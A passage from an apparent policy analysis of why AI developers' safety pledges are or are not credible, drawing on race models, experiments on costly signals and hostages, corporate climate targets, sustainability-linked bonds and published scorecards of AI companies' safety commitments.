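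Information about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. Transparency pledges that cover safety practices may help outsiders catch a firm breaking its safety commitments, but if they also cover capabilities, they may give every firm a reason to break those commitments.

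Restraint by a single firm may not help much either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each bear only part of the risk they create. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. If one laboratory slows down alone, the race doesn't slow, because the others still gain as much as before by speeding up. A careful firm that values its promise for its effect on the outcome might then see little point in keeping it. Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its own promise to pause.

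### Warnings between rivals

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a limited disaster would do little to restore restraint unless it changed what competitors stood to gain and lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. Companies might raise their estimate of the risk and still find it worthwhile to be first.

A warning from a competitor may have even less effect. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each have private evidence about an approaching danger and must decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they set the threshold for action too high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. If a laboratory discloses evidence selectively to make the danger look worse, its rival also trusts the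 shared evidence less.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, set aside the problem of trust by assuming that the warning is verifiably true. Such a warning can still make a rival speed up, because a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is probably well advanced. Suppose 60% of laboratories with such a finding are ahead, and a rival accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is ahead is at least 50%. An acceleration subtracts 100 from the payoff of a laboratory that is ahead and 50 from that of any other. Publishing a warning adds 80 to the laboratory's payoff, and preparing it subtracts an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300.

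In equilibrium, laboratories that are ahead publish 13% of the time and the others publish 20% of the time. A warning therefore comes from a leader exactly half the time, and the rival accelerates after 40% of warnings. If a subsidy raises the benefit to 120, the publication rates rise to 20% and 30%, but the rival accelerates after 60% of warnings. Someone who only counted published warnings would see the first change and miss the second. The developers whose findings matter most have the hardest time keeping a promise to publish dangerous findings, and keeping it gets harder as they pull ahead.

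Ding finds, however, that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke a rival. With a subsidy, the warnings may no longer reduce the expected risk.

### Remedies for each kind of change

Repeating a signal helps when a firm's type can shift. In the decay example, a firm that proved itself careful every three years would keep the belief that it is careful above 0.80 at each yearly review. Patell and Guest make a similar case for continuous diplomacy, which gives other states fresh evidence about a government's aims.

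For this purpose it helps if managers are free to stop paying, although Quek saw instalments that the sender could abandon as a weakness because they may not bind anyone. If new managers could cancel a yearly programme of outside testing but continue it, their choice is evidence about them, whereas a payment they can't escape is evidence only about the people who agreed to it. The programme still has to be one that an opportunistic firm would find too expensive. A firm can also sincerely pass the same test every year until the stakes double, so repetition does little to guard against growing temptation.

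A bond that stays in place after the managers who posted it leave also deals with a type shift, without customers having to find out who is in charge. It must consist of company assets held where new managers can't simply take them back. A bond of the founder's personal wealth would give the founder a strong reason to keep the promise but give a successor none. Any fixed sum will fail, though, if the gain from breaking the promise grows larger than it. Patell and Guest warn that if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today may seem trivial.

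The forfeit therefore needs to grow with the stakes. A developer could agree to give up all the profit from any forbidden release, which would remove the temptation whether that profit was 150 or 400, if detection were certain. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the forfeit would have to be twice the profit, and the firm might not have that much. The developer could also pledge shares instead of cash. A tenth of a company worth 1,500 is worth 150, and if the company grows to 4,000, the same shares are worth 400. This works as long as the temptation grows in proportion to the company's value. It would fail for a struggling developer that suddenly had a chance to overtake all its competitors.

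Making a safety promise conditional on what rivals do addresses the temptation that comes from competition. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated a population of AI developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. The developers race in pairs and tend to copy the most successful strategies. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe work, although they would collectively do better by being safe.

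Han and colleagues then let each pair sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and cheats can be slowed down by its partner, but doing so also slows the partner somewhat. In the lower part of the problem range, the most successful strategy was to sign, work safely if the other side signed too, cut corners if it didn't, and punish cheats. Agreements made unsafe work rarer in that part of the range for most strengths of punishment, though some cheats remained when punishing was inefficient. Developers that refused to sign faced no punishment, but they couldn't exploit the signers' restraint. The penalty also grows with the stakes, since a slowed developer stands to lose more when the prize is larger.

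The model probably understates the temptation to neglect safety in a real race. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying model, notes that the risk falls only on the unsafe player. A developer whose failure would also harm the public bears only part of the damage, as in Gan's model, and so has less reason to be careful.

Conditional promises are also fragile. If a developer's promise lapses when any of four rivals breaks theirs, and each rival has an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the promise has a 34% chance of lapsing that year. An opportunistic developer may also falsely claim that a rival broke its promise first. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because companies' internal models can be well ahead of their public ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which competitors observe a new capability only after a lag. During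 the lag, a developer might keep its promise after a rival has broken theirs, or break it because it wrongly fears that a rival already has. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves, which suggests that such mistakes are hard to avoid.

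## Experiments: which costs people believe and which change conduct

In theory, a signal works because observers consider which firms would accept its cost, and a hostage works because a firm would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. Experimenters have tested both ideas on students and people recruited online, who judged imaginary countries, well-known companies or an anonymous partner in a game. Participants sometimes ignored informative costs or rewarded uninformative gestures.

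### Four kinds of cost behind a threat

The broadest comparison comes from the paper in which Quek set out sunk, reducible, instalment and tied-hands costs. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. All read that Country X and Country Z were disputing territory, and that X had threatened war if Z did not withdraw.

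Quek randomly assigned each participant one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). In the sunk-cost version, X had paid and could not recover the money whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had paid but would get everything back if it carried out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed put, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

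| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from no cost to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

With each average based on about 140 people, a high sunk cost clearly made the threat more believable. The evidence for tied hands is weaker. If the cost made no difference, a gap of at least 0.46 would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. For instalment costs, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the rise may be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

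A sunk cost of 2 didn't help. Participants could see that X had paid 2 out of a possible 10. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. The ratings do dip slightly at 2 for three of the four kinds of cost, but each dip is small enough to be chance. A simpler explanation is that a bluffing country would also pay 2. A safety programme too small to deter an opportunistic firm has the same problem.

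Reducible costs look like the exception, since even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable. Quek conjectures that people expect a sender to want its money back, however little it paid. But a reducible cost gives the sender the same incentive as a tied-hands cost of the same size, just as money in escrow gives the same incentive as an equal penalty. Participants rated the two almost identically at 10 (4.95 and 4.91) and at 2 (4.04 and 4.18).

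The main difference between the versions is at a cost of zero, where ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though every version describes the same free threat. That gap of 1.34 must come almost entirely from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a cost of 10 for any kind of cost except reducible. In the tied-hands version, participants read that X would pay nothing if it carried out its threat, which may have made fighting sound low-cost. The results support the idea that people believe a sender with something to lose by backing down, but they are weak evidence that money in escrow would impress people more than a penalty of the same size.

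The effect of a high sunk cost also has two possible explanations. Participants may have inferred that only a determined country would spend so much, as they should according to signalling theory. Or they may have thought that X would fight to avoid having wasted the money. People often behave like this, and a chief executive might too, but that tendency would be a poor reason to trust a company after new managers had taken over.

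Quek's scenario differs from a safety pledge. X threatens to act, whereas a developer promises to hold back, and no time passes in the story, so X's leaders can't change. Participants also never learned what X would gain by backing down, so they couldn't compare the cost with the temptation. This is fairly realistic, because an AI company's customers usually don't know how much it would earn from a release that the pledge forbids. As for the sample, Quek cites a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which a group of elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

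### Informative signals that receivers ignored

People answering a survey lose nothing by misjudging a threat, but participants in the earlier experiments reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) played signalling games for real rewards, online and in a laboratory with people from MIT. Quek randomly made some senders more determined than others and let senders sink a cost to back up their threat. The cost was again 2 on a scale up to 10. The game had a unique separating equilibrium, so a receiver who reasoned as theorists do could have told determined senders from bluffers.

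Determined senders sank the cost more often, but receivers were just as likely to give way to a threat without the cost as to one with it. About half of those who received a threat without the cost gave way (51% online and 56% at MIT).

A careful developer could therefore pay for a safety programme that no opportunistic firm would fund, and still gain no trust. As discussed earlier, this could happen if customers expected a larger programme. In Quek's game, the costly signal failed to gain trust even though receivers had enough information to infer what the cost meant. A larger cost might have worked, as it did in his later survey, and so might repeated play with feedback, as in the Budapest signalling experiment.

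### Effort and gifts that earned too much trust

Receivers can also read too much into the effort behind a promise. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) compared promises that had the same content but took different amounts of effort to send. Receivers trusted more often when the promise had taken more effort, but the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. Theory would predict this if the effort was about as tiresome for dishonest senders as for honest ones.

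Recipients relied more on costlier promises, but when Bradley asked them directly, they did not believe that those promises were more likely to be kept. Perhaps they felt that someone who had gone to so much trouble deserved something in return. So if customers trust a company more after it makes an expensive gesture, that doesn't necessarily mean they have learned anything about the company, or even that they think they have.

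Danese and Mittone (2022), in *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, found a similar mismatch with small presents. They had 120 students at the University of Trento play a 20-round game. In each round, one student had 10 points, worth €10, and could send any number of them to a partner. The experimenters doubled the points sent, and the partner decided how many to return. One randomly drawn round determined each student's earnings. In some versions, the partner could first send a cheap gift, such as an eraser, a sweet or a Monopoly banknote.

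Among students who changed partners every round, those who received a gift sent about 1.2 points more than those who didn't. But sending a gift did not predict how much the giver would return. Danese and Mittone found that in about a third of cases among strangers, the gift was meant to attract money by making the giver seem more trustworthy than they were. Trust between strangers declined over the 20 rounds, possibly because students felt let down. Making gifts available did not significantly raise the average amount students sent, perhaps because anyone who sent no gift now looked worse.

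To make one gift more meaningful, the experimenters also ran two versions in which students first voted for an item, with a small prize for guessing the most popular choice, and everyone saw the result. The Monopoly banknote won, but students then sent it less often, and receiving it did not significantly increase trust. Apparently, convention can make an expense seem special without making it more persuasive.

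### A continuing relationship as a hostage

Having the same partner throughout made far more difference than a gift did. In the versions without gifts, students sent an average of 5.9 points to a permanent partner and 2.1 to a stranger. Permanent partners also returned 63% of the doubled sum, compared with 34% among strangers. Each version had only 20 students, but the gap is large.

This fits Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, since a student who kept all the points in one round risked getting none in the next. But permanent partners returned more points on average than the other student had sent in every round, including the last, even though the students knew when the game would end, which in theory should have made trust break down.

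Many of the students therefore seem to have valued fair dealing for its own sake, at least enough to give up a few euros. In the earlier model, this means their *v* was above zero. We can't infer that a company would also keep its promise in its last profitable year. The developer in the running example would gain $150 million by breaking its promise, and its managers answer to investors who may not share their scruples.

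### Changing the payoffs

Giving someone an eraser creates no financial reason to be honest afterwards, but posting a hostage does. In a typical two-person hostage game, both players first decide whether to post a hostage. Each then learns what the other decided and chooses whether to cooperate.

Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, ran several experiments on hostages in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, combined a formal model with a test of some scenarios, and Mlicki (1996), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism for Co-operation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied the same kind of conflict. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, reviewed this work before running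 their own experiments. They read the earlier work as supporting the prediction that people trust a player more after that player posts a hostage.

Vulnerability to punishment can serve as a hostage, just as a deposit can. In the experiment reported in *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2013), players in a prisoner's dilemma could choose how severely the other player could punish them. In one version they set their vulnerability outright, and in another they raised it in steps and could make each step depend on what the other player did. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Those who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable in the stepwise version, which led to more cooperation.

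Two rival developers could copy the stepwise version by agreeing to small penalties first and raising them as each saw the other do the same. Neither would then have to risk a large sum on an untested partner. But each player could see how vulnerable the other had become, and developers may not be able to. A developer would need to check that its rival's penalty was real and that someone would enforce it.

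Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game*, measured the effect of changing the payoffs to reduce the temptation to betray trust without removing it. Participants in Oman, the United States and Vietnam played in pairs. The first player could end the game, leaving each player with 10 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then reward that trust, which gave each player 15 points, or betray it, which gave the second player 25 and the first player 5. A point was worth $1 in the United States, and the experimenters used the price of a modest restaurant dinner to set comparable rewards elsewhere.

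Before deciding, the first player could add 5 points to any one of the payoffs. About two-thirds insured themselves by adding the points to what they would receive if the second player betrayed them. About a third offered a bonus by adding the points to what the second player would receive for being trustworthy. The bonus cut the second player's gain from betrayal from 10 points to 5, while insurance left it at 10.

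About half of second players were trustworthy after a bonus, compared with about one in six after insurance. If the share after a bonus was exactly half, first players who offered one and then trusted averaged 10 points, the same as if they had refused to play. Those who insured themselves still did better, averaging about 10.8.

These results suggest that a forfeit smaller than the temptation can still improve conduct, because some people care enough about fairness to resist a temptation of 5 but not one of 10. Gratitude may explain part of the improvement, since the second player knew that the first had chosen to offer a bonus instead of buying insurance. Developers would probably feel little gratitude toward a regulator who sets the penalty for all of them in advance.

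The insurance in this game cost the second player nothing. Similarly, a hospital that insured itself with an outside company against a faulty AI model would be protected from loss but would gain no influence over the developer.

### Inspections that a company offers or has to accept

According to the theory of hostages, a penalty of a given size deters a firm equally well whether the firm offers it or someone else imposes it. Nakayachi and Watabe suspected that the public would still draw different conclusions about the firm in the two cases, and tested this on real companies.

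Their first study drew usable answers from 193 Japanese university students. Each student read a real newspaper report that a well-known maker of musical instruments was recalling an electric piano because of a risk of electric shock. The students then read that the company had agreed to let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand and publish the results. The company had also promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception by management. In one version the company offered all this unprompted, and in the other it agreed after demands from the government and consumer groups.

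At the end of both stories, the committee inspected the factory repeatedly, found nothing wrong and disbanded. The company was then equally free to cut corners in either version, so any difference in the ratings had to come from what the students had inferred about its character.

On a five-point scale, students rated the company's motivation, which covered qualities such as honesty and concern for consumers, at 3.81 if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had acted under pressure. They also rated the company that volunteered as more able (3.54 against 2.94) and thought future incidents were less likely.

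This study alone left it unclear whether volunteering had raised the company's standing or giving in to pressure had lowered it, so Nakayachi and Watabe added a version without a hostage to their second study, of 307 students. This time the company was a famous fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand, where there was an outbreak of bird flu. In all three versions, the chain switched to chicken from elsewhere. The students rated it before and after reading the story.

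| Rating out of 5, after reading the story | Company offered inspections | Company accepted inspections under pressure | No inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Change in motivation rating from before | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Ability | 3.18 | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Confidence that there will be no further incidents | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| Intention to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

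When the company volunteered a hostage, it recovered almost all the trust in its motives that it had lost after the incident. An imposed hostage did no better than none, since the small difference between 2.65 and 2.48 could easily be chance. This is striking because students in the imposed version, unlike those in the version without a hostage, also read that independent inspectors had repeatedly cleared the company.

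Their reaction makes sense in signalling terms. Almost any company would accept inspections the government demanded, so accepting them is little evidence of whether a company is careful or opportunistic. A company with something to hide would be much more reluctant to invite in people who could close its factory. The offer therefore probably costs an opportunistic company more than a careful one, which is the condition in Raub's model for a hostage to work as a signal.

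Believing that a company had better motives did not always make students feel safer. In the fast-food study, they thought further incidents about equally likely in all three versions. After seeing this result, Nakayachi and Watabe suggested that the reason was that bird flu came from outside the company, which had limited control over it. AI developers may face a similar limit, since customers could believe that a company wants to keep its promise and still doubt that its tests would detect a dangerous model.

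Students who had liked the company beforehand responded more strongly to whether it had volunteered, though in the second study the evidence for this was weaker for ratings of motivation. Nakayachi and Watabe cite earlier research in which trusting people paid more attention to signs of untrustworthiness than distrustful people did. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer's voluntary commitment will do more to win back disappointed supporters than to convert critics.

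### What an imposed penalty can achieve

The last row of the table complicates the conclusion that imposed penalties earn a company nothing. Students were as willing to eat at the restaurant after imposed inspections as after voluntary ones, and in both cases more willing than without any. Apparently they didn't have to admire the company's motives to be willing to eat there. Nakayachi and Watabe thought that taste and convenience might have hidden an effect of volunteering. Or the students may have cared only whether the restaurant passed inspection.

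Other evidence that Nakayachi and Watabe cite is mixed. After Japan found a cow with BSE, or mad cow disease, the government greatly tightened its checks on beef. A company caught shipping infected meat would have faced ruin, yet many consumers went on avoiding beef for a long time, perhaps more from fear of the disease than from distrust of the producers. But in a 1993 survey, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked what would increase trust in a nuclear power plant. The only event with a substantial effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to shut the plant down.

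The answers from Slovic's respondents suggest that people may trust an organisation more once outsiders can stop it, even without evidence that its managers are unusually virtuous. An imposed penalty can therefore be good policy even if it doesn't improve the company's image. The respondents were not choosing between a plant that volunteered for outside control and one that had to accept it.

The developer gets less credit for terms that a regulator imposes than for the same terms offered earlier, so Nakayachi and Watabe advise companies to introduce monitoring and penalties before stakeholders demand them. But as more companies do this to improve their image, an offer will reveal less about their motives. A developer that expects regulation, for example, might volunteer for inspections it would soon have to accept anyway.

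### When the hostage goes back

The students risked nothing by their ratings in these stories, so Nakayachi and Watabe ran a third study with money. They gave each of 44 students 500 yen, about $5, and let the student send any part of it, in steps of 100 yen, to a partner who would take it to another room and have it tripled. The partner could then come back and split everything equally, or leave with all of it. If the student sent all 500 yen, the partner could leave with 2,000 yen or return and keep 1,000.

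The partner was secretly one of the experimenters. Before the student decided how much to send, the partner left a wallet and mobile phone in the room as a hostage, worth more than anyone could gain by leaving. In half the games the partner offered to do this, and in the other half the experimenter in charge ordered it. Students rated the partner's trustworthiness at 5.32 out of 9 after an offer and 4.20 after an order, but with the hostage in place they sent about the same amount either way.

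The experimenter then announced that leaving the wallet and phone had been a mistake and that the game would restart without them. This time the partner left the room with all their belongings and had a financial incentive not to return. Students whose partner had been ordered to leave a hostage now sent less than before, as expected without the hostage, but those whose partner had volunteered one sent more.

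The sums were tiny and only 43 students' results counted, but the game separates the two effects of a hostage unusually well. The wallet supported trust in both groups while it was on the table, but afterwards only the partner's offer to leave it there did. Similarly, a developer that volunteered for inspections might keep the public's confidence after dismissing the inspectors, even though it could then break its promise. The game did not test whether the students were right to trust a volunteer, because the partner followed the experimenters' instructions and always came back.

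## Field data: how often firms keep public pledges

In most experiments, a player gains a few dollars by breaking a promise. Companies' records show what happens when promises are expensive to keep. Climate pledges are useful evidence because many companies set numerical targets with deadlines, and a large batch came due in 2020. AI safety pledges are newer and vaguer, so researchers have mostly scored what companies have published about them.

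### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Their data came from a yearly survey by CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought. On average, companies aimed to cut emissions by about 24%.

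Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the company told CDP it had met it. They counted it as missed if the company was still reporting on it at the end and had fallen short. If the company stopped mentioning an unmet target before the final report but kept answering the survey, they classed the target as having disappeared.

| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
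|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Some companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year. Others had probably seen that they were going to fail. Jiang and colleagues checked the disappeared targets for total emissions against the companies' disclosed emissions and found that 63% of these companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 companies in the whole sample fell short, or 28% instead of 8.5%.

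Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) cites the airline Finnair as an example. In 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of them. Overambition doesn't explain the missed targets either, because more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Disappearances were common in industries where cutting emissions is hard. About 39% of energy companies' targets disappeared, though only two energy companies reported missing a target.

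Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information (34%, against 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may face more pressure to meet their targets, which would make dropping a target less damaging than missing it. If so, a penalty for breaking a pledge may have little effect unless it also applies to withdrawing the pledge.

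### How people reacted to missed targets

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed". The researchers also compared the companies that missed their targets with those that met them. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. However, one ratings agency did give lower scores to companies that missed easy targets.

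The companies had still benefited from announcing the targets. Their media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose, although their share prices did not. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that when companies miss a profit target, their share prices fall and their chief executives get smaller bonuses.

This does not show that people are indifferent to broken climate promises, because hardly anyone knew about them. The media covered missed targets at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. Headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the failure, and their shares did worse than expected by 4.2% and 5.8% respectively between the day before the article and ten days after it. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Share prices move for many reasons, so two cases prove little,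 but they suggest that exposure can hurt a company. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, so any penalty fell on companies that had been honest.

The forfeit *F* in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *F* ≥ *T* − *v*, was therefore close to zero for most of these companies, yet the majority met their targets. They may have valued keeping their word (a high *v*), or they may have had little to gain by breaking it (a low *T*). The figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the industries with the highest success rates included health care and finance, which emit relatively little carbon.

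### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond borrows from investors and sets a target, a way to measure it and a deadline. If it misses the target, it must pay them extra, usually through a higher interest rate. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* explains that the extra interest both penalises the company and compensates the investors. These are two of the functions of a hostage that Raub distinguished.

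Some loans work the same way. *Assessing the Potential of AI for Spatially Sensitive Nature-Related Financial Risks* (2024) discusses such loans for Brazilian beef producers and describes "step-up" clauses, which raise the interest rate if the company misses its target, and "step-down" clauses, which lower the rate if the company meets it. In Quek's scheme, a step-up is a tied-hands cost. A step-down is closer to a reducible cost, because the company pays the ordinary rate at first and earns a discount by meeting the target.

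The penalties are often small. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, says that an interest rate increase of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) is common, which adds €2.50 a year for every €1,000 borrowed. Because the penalty grows with the amount borrowed and not with what the company would save by missing the target, there is no reason to expect it to match those savings.

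The targets may also be easy or badly chosen, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Critics faulted a bond from the Brazilian meat company JBS because its target left out deforestation and methane from cattle, both obvious sources of emissions for a beef company. JBS could have met that target while emissions from these sources grew.

### Enel's missed target

The Italian energy company Enel, the largest corporate issuer of sustainability-linked bonds, had promised that its power stations would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. They emitted 160 grams. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*, Enel said it had burned more coal than expected because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies.

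The miss raised the interest rate by 25 basis points on ten bonds, worth about €10.2 billion in total. The extra interest therefore came to

€10.2 billion × 0.0025 = €25.5 million a year.

IEEFA put this at about 1% of Enel's interest bill and 0.1% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The yearly cost would also fall soon, because half the bonds were due for repayment in 2025 and 2026. TwentyFour estimated the total at about €83 million over the bonds' remaining life. Enel had calculated €80 million in advance, according to S&P Global (2023). *More ESG bond-risk trigger events likely* (The Star, 2023) reported that the research firm CreditSights had predicted €107 million, which it said would "barely move the dial" for a company of Enel's size.

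Enel had linked loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the rate on the loans would rise by only 5 basis points. Even if Enel borrowed the whole credit line, the increase would add €6.75 million a year in interest.

If burning the extra coal in 2023 was worth more than roughly €100 million to Enel, the bonds and loans together gave it no financial reason to stop. Outsiders can't tell what the coal was worth, but €100 million is only about 0.4% of a year's earnings by IEEFA's measure, so a gain that was small relative to earnings could have exceeded that amount.

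Enel did try to meet its target. Its power stations emitted 365 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2017, and by 2023 it had cut that by 205 grams, or 94% of the 217 grams it needed to cut. A penalty this small can hardly explain such a large change, so Enel must have had other reasons to cut emissions, whether commercial or principled. The war may well have caused the shortfall. If so, Enel lost what Raub calls its hostage partly through bad luck, and the loss is weak evidence about its character.

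The bondholders gained from the miss. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that on the day of Enel's announcement, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond with no link to the target. Bondholders could hardly have caused the miss, but they also had little financial reason to press Enel to avoid it. An investor quoted by IPE, a magazine for pension funds, worried that such episodes might weaken companies' motivation to meet their targets.

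The bonds kept Enel from quietly dropping the target, because it owed investors money if it failed and had to tell them so. The financial press covered the miss widely, whereas only three of the 88 misses in Jiang and colleagues' sample got any coverage. Much of the attention was due to Enel's prominence in this market, so the bonds don't explain all of the difference. Still, when the penalty is so small, the publicity may be more useful than the penalty.

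A fair test of whether the penalties work would compare similar companies with similar targets, some with bonds and some without. But companies choose whether to issue these bonds, and one that expects to miss its target has a reason to borrow another way.

### When a new chief executive takes over

An article from the University of Groningen puts the average tenure of chief executives at large listed companies at around seven to nine years. If the average is eight and chief executives are equally likely to leave in any year, about half of companies would have a new one within five years of making a pledge, and about three-quarters within ten. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studies pledges to reach net zero by mid-century. Such a pledge made in 2020 would probably have to outlast three or four chief executives.

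There is little direct evidence on how many pledges survive a change of leader. Jiang and colleagues broke down their results by industry, country and other factors, but not by whether the leader had changed. The nearest evidence is in *Green with anxiety*, where Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajsek (2024) examined whether a higher risk that the chief executive will be fired affects a company's environmental performance. Becoming greener usually requires long-term investment, and they argue that executives who fear for their jobs may focus on short-term returns instead. Their argument concerns current executives rather than successors, but it suggests that a pledge could weaken before the leader changes.

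A direct test would be hard to design because boards often fire chief executives after poor results, which are themselves a reason to cut spending on a pledge. Researchers could get around this by comparing companies that kept the same chief executive with companies whose chief executive died or retired on schedule between the pledge and its due date. Until someone does this, the yearly rates at which careful firms turned opportunistic in the earlier decay example remain guesses.

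### Scoring AI developers on the White House commitments

Most AI safety pledges have no due date and no agreed measure, so outsiders have to decide what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only staff who need its model weights access them. Two researchers separately searched each of the 16 companies' publications for answers. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

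OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Most of the others scored between 37% and 67%. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Ten or eleven of them scored nothing, and the average was 23% or 17%, depending on whether the data company Palantir got full marks or no points. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on this. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

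A low score on weight security doesn't necessarily mean a company's defences are weak, because it may have good reasons to keep them secret. High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking audio and images as AI-generated, but half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

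### Scoring safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a larger group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six other companies had promised a framework but not published one.

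Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored more than 50%. The frameworks were weak on finding unknown risks, on stating how much risk the company would accept, and on independent oversight. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to say later whether the company kept its pledge. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

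These scores measure how much a company has promised, so a company can score well and still break its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, yet xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. An earlier draft of the framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them.

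The most recent comparable scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 out of 4.3, and the French company Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33. The table shows the five companies that had published frameworks.

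| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: content of framework | Future of Life Institute: grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
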